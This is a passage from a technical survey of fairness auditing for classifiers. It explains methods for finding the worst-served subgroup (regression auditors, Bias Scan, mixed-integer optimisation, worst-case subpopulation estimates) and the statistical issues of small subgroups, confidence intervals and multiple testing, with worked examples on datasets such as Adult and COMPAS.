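Without weights, the planted subgroup ranks below a group of 20 people in which only one has the rarer label. Weights of 0.1 are enough to put it ahead. But with weights of 1, which Siegl and colleagues used to compare datasets, married people would rank far above it, although their AUC is only slightly below average. An auditor worried about small groups should therefore run the search at several weights.

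With the other two measures, each of the ten highest-ranked subgroups had less than 10% overlap with the planted one, measured as the number of people in both groups divided by the number in at least one. Average ranking loss could not have identified the planted subgroup, which had only about 11 negatives and therefore a maximum loss of about 11. Reversing the scores raised its loss from 1.07 to 9.93, but the loss for all the searched records was about 477, so the planted subgroup still looked better than the dataset as a whole.

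PR AUC was more likely to succeed than AUC but gave a weaker signal. In the planted subgroup it fell from 0.97 to 0.62, which was 0.32 below the overall value of 0.94. That shortfall was less than half the shortfall in AUC. About 80% of the planted subgroup were positive, and precision stays fairly high in such a group however badly the classifier ranks its members. Siegl and colleagues planted only one fault, so their test can't show how often AUC would succeed with subgroups of other sizes and label mixes.

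### Approximate search

Even with pruning, exact search becomes impractical when there are too many attributes. Sivaraman, Li and Perer (2025) note that level-by-level search and frequent-pattern mining both scale poorly to hundreds or thousands of them. Their tool, Divisi, uses a faster approximate search, which cannot guarantee that it has found the worst subgroup. Users can re-rank the results, for example by giving more weight to error rate or size, change a subgroup's conditions to see which ones matter, and view a map of how the subgroups overlap. Thirteen data scientists who tried it particularly valued the unexpected attributes it found. An audit restricted to race, sex and age doesn't need approximation, since Adult has only 179 conjunctions of these attributes. Approximation becomes useful when the auditor adds many other attributes, such as the thousands of diagnosis codes in medical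 records.

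## Finding the worst subgroup by learning or optimisation

An auditor can also look for the worst subgroup without listing the candidates. One way is to train a second classifier to predict the first one's errors from the protected attributes alone. Another is to treat the subgroup's definition as the unknown in an optimisation problem.

### Training a second classifier as the auditor

Kearns and colleagues built an auditor of the first kind for their size-weighted gap. For the false positive rate (FPR), the gap is a sum with one term per person:

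$$\alpha(G)\,\big(\text{FPR}(G)-\text{FPR}\big)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i\in G,\;y_i=0}\big(\hat y_i-\text{FPR}\big).$$

Here $\hat y_i$ is 1 if the classifier labels person $i$ positive and 0 otherwise, and $n$ is the number of people in the dataset. Every false positive in the subgroup raises the sum and every true negative lowers it. The auditor therefore needs a rule, based only on protected attributes, that selects a subgroup with as many false positives and as few true negatives as possible.

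This is a cost-sensitive classification problem, in which each record has its own cost for each label. The cost is 0 for leaving a person out and $\text{FPR}-\hat y_i$ for including them, which is negative for a false positive.

Suppose there are ten people, two of whom have a positive true label and so don't count towards the false positive rate. The classifier wrongly labels three of the other eight positive, so the false positive rate is 3/8, or 0.375.

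| Person | Woman | Over 60 | Classifier's label | Cost of including | Predicted cost | In the subgroup? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes | Positive | −0.625 | −0.50 | Yes |
| 2 | Yes | Yes | Positive | −0.625 | −0.50 | Yes |
| 3 | Yes | No | Positive | −0.625 | −0.25 | Yes |
| 4 | Yes | No | Negative | +0.375 | −0.25 | Yes |
| 5 | No | Yes | Negative | +0.375 | +0.25 | No |
| 6 | No | Yes | Negative | +0.375 | +0.25 | No |
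| 7 | No | No | Negative | +0.375 | +0.50 | No |
| 8 | No | No | Negative | +0.375 | +0.50 | No |

Finding the cheapest rule exactly can take too long, so Kearns and colleagues use a shortcut based on linear regression:

1. Calculate the cost of including each person.
2. Fit a linear regression that predicts this cost from the protected attributes. In the example, the predicted cost is 0.5, minus 0.75 for a woman, minus 0.25 for someone over 60.
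3. Put everyone with a predicted cost below zero in the subgroup.

The result is always a threshold function, and here it is "women". Person 4 is included even though her prediction was correct, because the attributes can't separate her from person 3. Women have an FPR of 75% and a size-weighted gap of 0.15. Women over 60 have an FPR of 100%, but their size-weighted gap is only 0.125 because there are half as many of them. To find subgroups with unusually low rates, the auditor repeats the procedure with the signs of the costs reversed.

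The shortcut fails completely on the fairness gerrymandering example, where the false positives are blue men and green women. Being blue goes with more false positives among men and equally fewer among women, so the two effects cancel and the regression predicts a cost of zero for everyone. It finds no subgroup, although "blue men" is in the family and has an FPR of 100% against 50% overall. Adding a column that marks blue men would solve the problem, but the auditor would have to think of it.

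Any gap the auditor finds is real in the data, since anyone can check it by counting the people in the subgroup. But a larger gap may exist in another subgroup, so the result is only a lower bound on the worst gap, as Kearns and colleagues acknowledge in their empirical study. A small gap from a heuristic auditor is therefore weak evidence that a classifier treats every subgroup alike.

### The brute-force check

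Kearns and colleagues tested whether their auditor was missing large gaps in Communities and Crime, a dataset of 1,994 US communities. The classifier predicted whether a community had a high rate of violent crime, and they trained it in rounds. In each round the auditor looked for the subgroup with the largest gap, and the training algorithm then penalised gaps on the subgroups found so far. To check the auditor, they cut the protected attributes from 18 to two, the percentages of white and black residents. With only two attributes, they could calculate the gap directly for a grid of 400 threshold functions.

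In the first round, the largest gap in the brute-force check was 0.028, and 61% of the subgroups had a gap above 0.02. A gap of 0.02 means a 20-percentage-point difference in the false positive rate for a subgroup that makes up a tenth of the population. Communities with many white and few black residents had higher false positive rates. By round 1,301, the largest gap on the grid was below 0.0028.

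With two attributes, the heuristic auditor was good enough to guide the training to a classifier with almost no gaps. The check is weaker evidence of the auditor's accuracy in a single audit, because Kearns and colleagues do not compare the auditor's own findings with the brute-force figures. Two attributes are also much easier to search than 18, and the grid covered only threshold functions with a cut-off of zero.

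### What the hardness result rules out

No shortcut for finding the worst subgroup can be both fast and reliable on every dataset. Kearns and colleagues proved this by showing that auditing is equivalent to weak agnostic learning. In that task, if some rule in a fixed class predicts a label clearly better than a coin toss, a program has to find a rule in the class that also does better than a coin toss. "Agnostic" means that even the best rule in the class may make mistakes.

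The connection is easiest to see for the share of people who receive a positive label. Suppose a classifier gives a positive label to half of all people, but to 80% of a subgroup that makes up a fifth of the population. The size-weighted gap is 0.2 × (0.8 − 0.5) = 0.06. Someone who guessed "positive" for every member of the subgroup and "negative" for everyone else would match the classifier's decision 62% of the time. When half of all labels are positive, the guesser's advantage over a coin toss is always twice the size-weighted gap. Finding the subgroup with the largest size-weighted gap therefore means finding the subgroup whose membership best predicts the classifier's decisions, and a fast method for either task would provide one for the other. The same argument covers false positive rates if the auditor keeps only people with a negative true label.

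Agnostic learning is hard even for simple rules. Under standard assumptions in complexity theory, there are datasets on which no algorithm can audit all conjunctions of yes-or-no attributes, or all threshold functions, in polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the number of attributes. But this result concerns the worst possible data. Auditing and agnostic learning are equivalent on each dataset, so a heuristic that learns well on a particular dataset can also audit it well. Auditing is limited by computing time rather than a shortage of records, since the number of records needed for reliable estimates grows only in proportion to the number of attributes.

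Hsu, Huang and Juba (2024), in *Distribution-Specific Auditing for Subgroup Fairness*, asked whether the problem is easier when the attributes follow a Gaussian distribution, or bell curve. For threshold functions whose boundary passes through the centre of the data, they gave a polynomial-time algorithm that comes within any chosen tolerance of the worst gap. The degree of the polynomial rises as the tolerance shrinks, so a precise audit could still be slow. For threshold functions in general, they showed that, under a standard cryptographic assumption, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee finding even a small fraction of the worst gap or reliably determine whether an unfair subgroup exists.

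This is of little use to an auditor of demographic subgroups. A boundary through the centre puts exactly half the population in the subgroup, but audits mostly concern minorities. Also, neither race nor sex follows a bell curve. Hsu and colleagues consider conjunctions the more natural family for audits and suggest that stronger guarantees may be possible for them, but leave this for future work.

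### Scan statistics

Scan statistics were developed to detect anomalies such as outbreaks of disease. Zhang and Neill (2016), in *Identifying Significant Predictive Bias in Classifiers*, adapted them to classifiers that output probabilities. Their method, Bias Scan, looks for the subgroup whose outcomes fit the classifier's probabilities worst. It compares two explanations of the data. In one, every probability $\hat p_i$ is right. In the other, the true odds in subgroup $G$ are $q$ times the predicted odds. The score is the logarithm of how much more likely the second explanation makes the observed outcomes, using the best value of $q$:

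$$\text{score}(G)=\max_q\Big[\log q\sum_{i\in G}y_i-\sum_{i\in G}\log\big(1-\hat p_i+q\,\hat p_i\big)\Big].$$

The auditor restricts $q$ to values above 1 to find people whose risk the classifier understates, and to values below 1 to find people whose risk it overstates.

The subgroup with the highest score does not necessarily have the lowest accuracy. In the invented example below, everyone within a subgroup has the same predicted probability, and the classifier labels them all negative because their probabilities are under the 50% threshold.

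| Subgroup | People | Predicted probability | Share positive | Accuracy | Best $q$ | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men over 80 | 20 | 20% | 40% | 60% | 2.7 | 2.1 |
| Women under 30 | 1,000 | 20% | 26% | 74% | 1.4 | **10.5** |
| Men aged 30 to 50 | 1,000 | 45% | 45% | 55% | 1.0 | 0 |

Accuracy is lowest for men aged 30 to 50, but their score is zero because their predicted probabilities are right. The probabilities are furthest off for men over 80, but there are only 20 of them. Bias Scan would report women under 30, for whom the error is modest but the evidence is strongest. The score is roughly proportional to the number of people times the square of the error in their probabilities, so it favours large subgroups, though less than the size-weighted gap does. In this literature, "most significant" means least likely to be due to chance, which is a poor guide to how badly the classifier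 serves each person.

Zhang and Neill also describe a version that looks for subgroups with more wrong labels than the predicted probabilities imply. In a credit dataset, it found a subgroup whose predicted and observed default rates were both 61%. The classifier was right on average but overconfident about both the low-risk and the high-risk members of the subgroup.

Bias Scan allows several values per attribute, which produces too many subgroups to check individually, so the search improves one attribute at a time:

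1. Start with some subgroup.
2. Pick an attribute at random and drop its condition, so that all its values are allowed.
3. Find the set of values for that attribute that gives the highest score, keeping the other conditions fixed.
4. Do the same for the other attributes, and repeat until a full pass no longer raises the score.

The third step is fast because, for a fixed $q$, the score is a sum over people, so each value of the attribute raises or lowers it independently of the other values. The best set contains all the values that raise it. As $q$ moves away from 1, values drop out of this set one by one and never return, so there are at most as many sets to compare as there are values. For an attribute with 16 levels of education, that is at most 16 sets instead of all 65,535 non-empty ones.

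Each step is exact, but the search may still miss the worst subgroup. It can stop at a subgroup where changing any single attribute would not give a worse-performing one, even if changing two at once would. Restarting from several random subgroups makes this less likely but cannot rule it out.

In simulations, Zhang and Neill compared Bias Scan with the lasso, a form of regression that keeps only the most useful terms. They planted errors in the probabilities for 100 people. When these people all shared one combination of two or three attribute values, the lasso detected the problem more often. When the errors were spread over several related combinations, Bias Scan detected about 60% of them and the lasso about 25%. The scan has this advantage because it pools weak signals from neighbouring subgroups.

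Kearns and colleagues object that considering all possible subgroups risks false discoveries. To address this, Zhang and Neill generate artificial outcomes from the classifier's probabilities, repeat the search on them, and check whether the top score on the real data exceeds what an unbiased classifier would produce. This guards against false discoveries, but it does not show that the reported subgroup is the worst one.

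Bias Scan compares each subgroup with its own predictions, so it does not define a protected class. Conditional Bias Scan, by Boxer and colleagues, adds one. To scan for false positives that affect women, for example, it keeps only people with a negative true label. It uses the men's records to estimate how likely the classifier would be to label each woman positive if it treated her like a man with the same other attributes, giving more weight to men who resemble the women. It then applies the same score and search as Bias Scan, with these estimates in place of the classifier's probabilities. Other settings cover false negatives, precision and calibration. A poor model of how the classifier treats men can look like bias against women.

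Boxer and colleagues tested Conditional Bias Scan on 100 partly artificial datasets based on COMPAS, with a bias planted in each. It located the affected people much more accurately than the auditor of Kearns and colleagues or the multiaccuracy method of Kim and colleagues. But it had an advantage, because the planted subgroups had exactly the form it searches for.

### Exact search by mixed-integer optimisation

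Mixed-integer optimisation solves problems in which some of the unknowns must be whole numbers. A general-purpose program called a solver divides up the possible answers and uses bounds to rule out some of them without checking each one. If the solver finishes, its answer is provably the best one.

Němeček, Kozdoba and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Detection via Maximum Subgroup Discrepancy*, used this approach to find the conjunction whose share differs most between two sets of people. For an audit, the two sets can be those whom the classifier labels positive and those whom it labels negative:

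$$\text{MSD}=\max_{G\in\mathcal G}\big|\Pr(G\mid\text{labelled positive})-\Pr(G\mid\text{labelled negative})\big|.$$

Němeček and colleagues proved in a 2026 paper that the subgroup with the largest difference in shares also has the largest size-weighted gap in positive labels. For any subgroup, the difference in shares equals the size-weighted gap divided by $r(1-r)$, where $r$ is the share of all people labelled positive. Since $r$ is the same for every subgroup, both measures rank the subgroups in the same order.

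Hsu and colleagues point out that this kind of gap can be measured for any yes-or-no fact about a decision, so the two sets can also be the people the classifier got wrong and those it got right. In the hospital example, people aged 50 to 70 made up 200 of the 300 mistakes (66.7%) but only 800 of the 1,700 correct decisions (47.1%). The difference is 19.6 points, which equals the group's weighted accuracy gap of 2.5 points divided by 0.85 × 0.15. As before, taking the absolute value ranks the under-50s first, with a difference of 24.7 points, so the auditor should have the solver search only for groups that are overrepresented among the mistakes.

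To describe the problem to the solver, let $u_j$ be 1 if condition $j$ is part of the subgroup's definition, and let $z_i$ be 1 if person $i$ is a member. Let $x_{ij}$ be 1 if person $i$ meets condition $j$. The solver maximises the difference in shares subject to

$$z_i\le 1-u_j(1-x_{ij}),\qquad z_i\ge 1-\sum_j u_j(1-x_{ij}),\qquad \sum_i z_i\ge s.$$

If the subgroup is defined as "women over 60", the first constraint excludes a man over 60 because he fails one of the conditions, and the second includes a woman over 60 because she meets both. The third constraint is the minimum subgroup size, which Němeček and colleagues set at ten people.

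They tested the method on ten US census datasets with up to 14 protected attributes, which can produce more than five billion conjunctions. With a limit of ten minutes per run, the solver found the best subgroup and proved it was the best in all but 13 of about 250 runs. The exceptions came from three datasets with many attributes and many records.

They also proved how far the true maximum can exceed the measured one. With $d$ yes-or-no attributes and at least $N$ people in each set, the excess is, with probability at least $1-2\delta$, no more than

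$$4\sqrt{\frac{2d+\log(2/\delta)}{2N}}.$$

The number of people needed for a given margin therefore grows in proportion to the number of attributes, whereas for several older measures of the difference between two populations it grows exponentially. Even so, with 20 yes-or-no attributes and 95% confidence, a margin of 0.05 requires about 142,000 people in each set. Smaller samples often gave a similar answer in practice, but the formula gives no useful assurance to an auditor who has only the 1,000 records of German credit.

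The solver also makes it possible to test the regression shortcut. In the 2026 paper, Němeček and colleagues drew samples of 50,000 people from five Californian census datasets and audited the true labels as if they were a classifier's decisions. For conjunctions, the solver found the worst subgroup every time and proved it was the worst. For threshold functions, it could not finish within 10,000 seconds, but it consistently found notably larger gaps than GerryFair, the published software of Kearns and colleagues. The solver often started from GerryFair's answer, which gave it an advantage, but the larger gaps still show that GerryFair had missed the worst subgroup. GerryFair could therefore pass a classifier as fair when a subgroup in the family it searches exceeds the limit.

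Exact search is limited by its solver, which needs a problem that is linear in the unknowns. A subgroup's accuracy is a ratio of two unknowns, its number of correct decisions and its size, so these papers maximise size-weighted gaps instead. An auditor who wants the lowest accuracy could use the solver to check whether any subgroup above the size floor has an error rate over 30%, then over 35%, and so on, because each check is linear.

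The proof also depends on the solver working correctly. Hsu and colleagues warn that commercial solvers owe some of their speed to rounding and to complicated shortcuts that can introduce errors. An auditor can easily check a reported subgroup by counting, but it is much harder to check that no worse one exists. *humancompatible.detect* (2025), a Python toolkit, makes the search available to auditors and can test a single named subgroup against a chosen tolerance.

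### The worst share of people, without a description

Li, Namkoong and Xia (2021), in *Evaluating model performance under worst-case subpopulations*, gave up on describing the subgroup. The auditor chooses some attributes $Z$ and a share $\alpha$, such as 20%. The method then estimates the average loss, for example the error rate, over the worst part of the population that makes up at least that share. Let $\mu(Z)$ be the expected loss for people with attributes $Z$. The worst-case loss is

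$$W_\alpha=\min_\eta\Big\{\frac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb E\big[\max(\mu(Z)-\eta,\,0)\big]+\eta\Big\}.$$

The best $\eta$ is the value of $\mu(Z)$ that a share $\alpha$ of people exceed or equal, so the formula averages the expected loss over the worst-off share. Finance uses the same calculation to measure the average loss in the worst cases. In this invented example, $\alpha$ is 20%:

| Group | Share of people | Expected error rate | Part of the worst 20% |
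|---|---|---|---|
| Women over 70 | 5% | 40% | 5% |
| Men under 25 | 10% | 30% | 10% |
| Women aged 25 to 40 | 25% | 20% | 5% |
| Everyone else | 60% | 5% | None |

The best $\eta$ is 0.20, and $W_\alpha$ is 30%. No subgroup defined by these attributes and containing at least a fifth of the population can have an error rate above 30%. This is an upper bound on the worst subgroup's error rate, whereas a heuristic auditor gives a lower bound. If $W_\alpha$ is acceptable, the auditor can stop looking for large, badly served subgroups.

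If the figure is too high, the auditor doesn't know whom to help. The worst 20% in the example combines older women, young men and some unspecified women aged 25 to 40. It would be hard to design a remedy for this mixture or to show that anyone had discriminated against it. The figure can also be much higher than the error rate of any subgroup with a simple description.

The expected loss $\mu(Z)$ has to be estimated, because the data show only whether each decision was right. Li and colleagues split the data in two, train a model on one part to predict the loss from $Z$, and average its highest predictions on the other part. They then swap the parts and average the two results. Taking the 20% of people with the worst individual results would not work, because the overall error rate in the example is 13%, so that group would include every mistake and have an error rate of 65%. If their model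 misses real differences between people, their estimate is too low and no longer gives an upper bound. The possible error in the estimate also grows in proportion to $1/\alpha$, which makes small shares of the population harder to assess.

To choose the share, Li and colleagues suggest starting from a group that the auditor wants to protect. In data on doses of warfarin, a blood thinner, when patients aged 50 or over were grouped by race, the smallest group made up 5% of the data, so a share of 5% would cover all these groups. Alternatively, the auditor can set the highest acceptable loss and find the smallest share for which the worst-case loss stays below it.

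### How the methods compare

The table includes exhaustive search for comparison. The other methods are useful when the list of subgroups is too long for it.

| Method | What it searches | What it optimises | What it guarantees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exhaustive search | Conjunctions | Any criterion | The worst subgroup in the data |
| Regression auditor (Kearns and colleagues) | Threshold functions | Size-weighted gap in error rates or positive labels | A lower bound on the worst gap |
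| Auditor for Gaussian data (Hsu and colleagues) | Threshold functions that contain half the population | Gap in positive labels or errors | Close to the worst gap, if the data are Gaussian |
| Bias Scan (Zhang and Neill) | Sets of values for each attribute | Evidence that the probabilities are wrong | A subgroup that no change to one attribute improves |
| Conditional Bias Scan (Boxer and colleagues) | The same, within a protected class | Evidence of a difference from similar people outside the class | The same as Bias Scan |
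| Mixed-integer optimisation (Němeček and colleagues) | Conjunctions | Difference in shares, equivalent to the size-weighted gap | The worst subgroup in the data, if the solver finishes |
| Worst-case subpopulation (Li and colleagues) | Every part of the population above a chosen share | Average loss | An upper bound for all subgroups of that size, if the loss model is accurate, but no description |

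## Telling a badly served subgroup from a small one

Even a perfect search finds only the worst subgroup in the data. Some subgroup always comes last even if the classifier serves everyone equally well, and it is often a small one because small subgroups have the noisiest results.

Suppose a classifier has a true accuracy of 85% in each of 100 separate subgroups, and the audit data contain 20 people from each. The number of errors in one subgroup follows a binomial distribution, so the probability of exactly $k$ errors is

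$$\Pr(k)=\binom{20}{k}\,0.15^{k}\,0.85^{20-k}.$$

An observed accuracy of 65% or less means at least seven errors. The probability of six or fewer errors is 0.978, so the probability of seven or more is 0.022. The probability that none of the 100 subgroups scores this low is $0.978^{100}$, or about 0.11, so the probability that at least one does is 0.89.

On average, the lowest of the 100 accuracies would be about 63%, or 22 points below the true value, because the lowest of many noisy estimates tends to be too low. This selection effect shrinks as subgroups grow. The lowest accuracy would average about 78% with 200 people in each subgroup and about 83% with 2,000.

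### Intervals and two ways to rank them

One response is to attach a margin of error to each subgroup's accuracy. Count each correct decision as 1 and each wrong one as 0. A single decision then has a variance of $m(G)(1-m(G))$, and the average of $n$ independent decisions has that variance divided by $n$. The square root of the result is the standard error. In large samples, the estimates follow a bell curve, and 90% of a bell curve lies within 1.64 standard errors of its centre. Himmelreich and colleagues therefore use the interval

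$$m(G)\pm 1.64\sqrt{\frac{m(G)\,(1-m(G))}{n}}.$$

The true accuracy should lie above this range about 5% of the time and below it about 5% of the time. The formula assumes that the records are independent, so the range will be too narrow if, for example, many of them come from the same families.

Himmelreich and colleagues propose two rules based on this interval. The optimist presumes that the classifier is accurate enough until the data show otherwise, and looks for the subgroup with the lowest upper end. The pessimist presumes the opposite and looks for the subgroup with the lowest lower end. In this invented example they disagree:

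| Subgroup | People | Observed accuracy | Lower end | Upper end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women over 80 | 20 | 65% | **47.5%** | 82.5% |
| Men under 30 | 1,000 | 75% | 72.8% | **77.2%** |

The optimist picks the young men, because the data rule out an accuracy of 80% for them but not for the older women. The pessimist picks the older women, whose accuracy could be below 50%. The same pattern appears in the real dataset Adult, where the optimist's worst subgroup has 4,256 people and the pessimist's has ten.

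Small subgroups can wrongly pass under the optimist's rule and wrongly fail under the pessimist's. Suppose the auditor requires 70% accuracy. Under the optimist's rule, a subgroup of 1,000 fails if its observed accuracy is below about 67%, but a subgroup of 20 fails only if the classifier gets ten or fewer people right. Under the pessimist's rule, a subgroup of 20 passes only if the classifier gets at least 17 right, so one with a true accuracy of 85% would fail 35% of the time. The optimist's rule therefore suits an auditor about to accuse someone of running a bad classifier, and the pessimist's suits one deciding whether a classifier is safe to use.

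The optimist's rule could also reward an organisation for not collecting data, since it is less likely to fail a subgroup with few records. Himmelreich and colleagues tested for this by training models on 10%, 20% and so on up to 100% of the worst subgroup's records. The upper end mostly rose as they added records, apparently because the models improved. But extra records don't improve a finished classifier, so an organisation that only audits one still has an incentive not to collect them.

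### Where the formula breaks

If the classifier makes no errors in a subgroup, $m(G)$ is 1 and the margin is zero, however small the subgroup is. The optimist's rule can then rank a perfectly classified subgroup as the worst. In Ricci, a small dataset on promotion exams for firefighters, the classifier made no errors on the 27 black candidates, so both ends of their interval were 100%. Its accuracy on the 68 white candidates was 99%, with an upper end of 101%. The black candidates had the lower upper end, so they were ranked as the worst subgroup.

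The lower end can be just as meaningless. In another dataset, one subgroup had only one person, and two of the three models classified that person correctly. The formula gives an accuracy range of −11% to 144%.

Three standard intervals avoid both problems:

- The Wilson interval contains every possible true accuracy that lies within 1.64 standard errors of the observed one. It computes the standard error from the possible true value instead of the observed value, so the margin does not vanish when there are no errors.
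- The Clopper–Pearson interval uses exact binomial probabilities. It contains the true accuracy at least as often as promised, but is usually wider than necessary.
- A Bayesian interval starts from a prior, a distribution that describes which accuracies are plausible before seeing the data, and updates it with the subgroup's results.

For a subgroup of 27 people with no errors, the lower end of the interval is 90.9% with the Wilson method, 89.5% with Clopper–Pearson and 89.9% with a Bayesian method whose prior treats all accuracies as equally likely. For small subgroups, choosing among these three matters much less than avoiding the original formula.

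### A test that adapts to subgroup size

Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues (2025), in *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness*, combine a normal approximation for large subgroups with a Bayesian interval for small ones. Their method, SAFT, compares the share of a subgroup that gets a positive decision with the share among everyone else:

1. Count the positive and negative decisions inside the subgroup and outside it, which gives four counts.
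2. If all four are at least 30, calculate the difference between the two shares and a 95% interval from the bell curve.
3. Otherwise, start from a prior that treats all divisions of the population among the four categories as equally likely, and update it with the counts. Draw many sets of four probabilities from the result, compute the difference for each set, and keep the middle 95%.
4. Report a disparity if the interval does not include zero.

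One subgroup in Adult shows why the second method is necessary. The test data contained two girls under 18 whose race was recorded as "other", and the classifier predicted a low income for both. The normal approximation puts the gap between them and everyone else at −20.4 to −19.2 percentage points, which is too narrow a range for a sample of two. The Bayesian interval runs from −19.0 to +48.8 points, so it supports no conclusion. Bootstrapping, which estimates uncertainty by repeatedly resampling the data, gives the same narrow interval as the normal approximation, because every resample that includes the girls has only low-income predictions for them.

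The prior has a large influence on a subgroup this small. The girls received two negative decisions and no positive ones, yet the prior puts their expected rate of positive decisions at 25%, higher than everyone else's 20%. The interval is wide enough to prevent a false conclusion, but its midpoint is not a reliable estimate. For the 1,522 black people in the test data, the two methods give almost the same interval, −13.0 to −9.7 points and −12.7 to −9.7 points.

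The cut-off of 30 is a rule of thumb. Ferrara and colleagues counted the disparities that SAFT reported on Adult over 20 random splits of the data. They found 1,159 with a cut-off of 1, which almost always selects the normal approximation, and 1,098 with a cut-off of 10. The total hardly changed at higher cut-offs.

They also calculated how extreme a small subgroup's results must be for the test to detect a disadvantage. If 30% of all decisions are negative, a subgroup of ten needs at least six negative decisions. If half are negative, it needs at least nine. If 90% are negative, the test can't detect a disadvantage in a subgroup of fewer than 35 people, even if all its decisions are negative.

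These limits concern positive-decision rates and do not carry over directly to accuracy. In an accuracy audit, errors take the place of negative decisions and are usually rarer. If a classifier labels 85% of people correctly, it has a 2.25% chance of getting both members of a pair wrong, so even two people could produce a statistically significant result. An audit with hundreds of tiny subgroups will contain many such pairs by chance.

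Large subgroups pose the opposite problem, because SAFT flags any gap that is clearly not zero, even one too small to matter. On the Adult dataset, it flagged one large subgroup whose gap was below the 10-point limit some auditors use. An auditor should therefore look at the interval for the gap as well as whether SAFT flagged the subgroup.

### Allowing for the number of subgroups

An auditor who tests 100 subgroups at the 5% level should expect about five false alarms if nothing is wrong. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of tests. It keeps the chance of even one false alarm below 5%, whether or not the subgroups overlap.

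The correction makes poor accuracy harder to detect, mostly in small subgroups. In the example with 20 people per subgroup and an expected accuracy of 85%, a single test needs seven errors for a significant result, while the corrected test needs ten. If one subgroup's true accuracy were 65%, the single test would detect the problem 58% of the time and the corrected test only 12% of the time. With 100 people in that subgroup, the corrected test would detect it more than 90% of the time.

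The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is less strict. It limits the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of false alarms among the subgroups that the auditor reports. The auditor calculates each subgroup's p-value, which is the probability of a result at least that bad if nothing were wrong, and sorts the p-values from lowest to highest. With 100 subgroups and a limit of 10%, the threshold is 0.001 for the lowest p-value, 0.002 for the second lowest, and so on. The auditor finds the last p-value in the list that is at or below its threshold and reports that subgroup and all those before it. A p-value of 0.004 meets its threshold only if at least three other subgroups have lower ones.

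### Bounds that hold for every subgroup at once

Overlapping subgroups share people, so their estimates tend to rise and fall together. Bonferroni ignores this and demands more evidence than necessary. Cherian and Candès (2023), in *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing*, use the overlap to calculate bounds that hold for every subgroup simultaneously:

1. Draw a new dataset of the same size from the audit data, with replacement, so that some people appear twice and others not at all.
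2. For each subgroup, calculate how far its result in the new dataset is from its original result, scaled for the subgroup's size.
3. Record the largest scaled difference across all subgroups.
4. Repeat this several hundred times, and take the value $t^*$ that the largest difference exceeds in only 5% of the repetitions.

Each subgroup's margin then comes from the same $t^*$. In the version that Cherian and Candès recommend for most audits, the margin is

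$$t^*\,\hat\sigma\,\frac{\max\big(\alpha(G),\,p_*\big)^{3/2}}{\alpha(G)^2},$$

where $\alpha(G)$ is the subgroup's share of the data, $\hat\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the criterion in the whole dataset, and $p_*$ is a cut-off such as 1%. Above the cut-off, the margin is proportional to $1/\sqrt{\alpha(G)}$, as in an ordinary interval. Because $\hat\sigma$ comes from everyone, a subgroup with no errors still gets a margin above zero.

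Below the cut-off, the margin grows much faster as subgroups shrink. A subgroup with 0.1% of the data has a margin 100 times as large as a subgroup with 1%, whereas an ordinary interval would be only about three times as wide. The bounds remain valid for such subgroups but are too wide to use. The auditor can lower $p_*$, but the method depends on estimates that become unreliable for very small subgroups.

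The auditor can look at the results before picking whichever subgroup seems worst, and that subgroup's bound is still valid because the calculation already allowed for every subgroup in the family. The method assumes held-out, independent records, a criterion with a limited range, and a family that is not too complex. An audit of accuracy over conjunctions can easily meet these conditions.

The guarantee is exact only in very large samples. Cherian and Candès tested it on artificial data with overlapping subgroups, aiming for all the bounds to hold in 90% of trials. They all held in 84% of trials with 100 records and 88% with 1,600. Of the subgroups whose true error was below a set limit, the method certified 15% with 100 records and 74% with 1,600.

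Cherian and Candès use the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure to flag subgroups that do badly, but not to certify those that do well, because they reason that a false alarm does less harm than a false assurance. In the COMPAS data, they looked for subgroups with a false positive rate at least 5 percentage points above the average, and limited the false discovery rate to 10%. The procedure flagged most groups of defendants under 25. In a test on California census records, where they could check each report against a much larger dataset, the actual share of false alarms was at most 4.5%. This is well under the 10% limit, which suggests that the procedure also misses some real problems.

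### Searching on one part of the data and testing on another

An auditor can also remove the selection effect by measuring the worst subgroup again on new people. In the example with 100 equally well-served subgroups, the worst one's observed accuracy averages about 63%, but the same subgroup would average 85% on new people.

In SubROC, Siegl and colleagues divide a dataset at random into four equal parts, for training the classifier, searching for subgroups, testing their significance and evaluating the results. For each subgroup that the search returns, they draw 1,000 random sets of people from the third part, each with the same size and balance of labels as the subgroup. The p-value is the share of these sets on which the classifier does at least as badly as on the subgroup. Matching the balance of labels matters because measures such as PR AUC depend on it.

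They then apply the Benjamini–Yekutieli correction, a stricter version of Benjamini–Hochberg that is valid however the subgroups overlap. With five subgroups and a limit of 5%, the lowest p-value must be at most 0.0044. Without a separate search, the correction would have to cover every subgroup the search could have returned. For the 24,479 conjunctions of five attributes in Adult, the lowest p-value would need to be below 0.0000002.

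Splitting therefore makes each test much easier to pass, but leaves less data for it. German credit has only 1,000 records, so each part has 250, and a subgroup with 4% of the population would have about ten people in the test. The search is also noisier, so it may return the wrong subgroups, and the test cannot recover any that the search missed. A significant result confirms that a subgroup does badly, but not that it does worst.

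With 1,000 random sets, the test also cannot distinguish a probability of one in 2,000 from one in a million. That precision is enough for five subgroups but not for hundreds.

### Significant excess

A yes-or-no verdict does not distinguish a large, well-supported gap from one that barely passes the test. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026), published in November, replaces the verdict with a number, the significant excess. If the interval for a subgroup's gap runs from $\ell$ to $u$, the excess is

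$$E(G)=\begin{cases}\max(0,\ \ell) & \text{if the estimated gap is zero or more,}\\ \max(0,\ -u) & \text{if it is negative.}\end{cases}$$

Suppose a subgroup's true positive rate is 15 points below everyone else's, with an interval from −22 to −8. Its significant excess is 8 points, the part of the gap that chance cannot easily explain. If the interval were −32 to +2, the excess would be zero. Ranking disadvantaged subgroups by excess puts the one whose gap has the lowest upper end first, which is the optimist's rule applied to gaps.

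The paper computes the excess with SAFT's intervals, without correcting for the number of subgroups, and averages it over all subgroups. It also counts the subgroups whose gaps are significant after the Benjamini–Hochberg correction. The table gives results for ordinary neural networks, averaged over random splits of each dataset.

| Dataset | People in the audit | Subgroups tested | Subgroups with a significant gap | Mean significant excess |
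|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 40,700 | 221 | 61 | 2.0 points |
| COMPAS | 2,483 | 35 | 27 | 12.9 points |
| German credit | 500 | 31 | 0.3 | 0.1 points |

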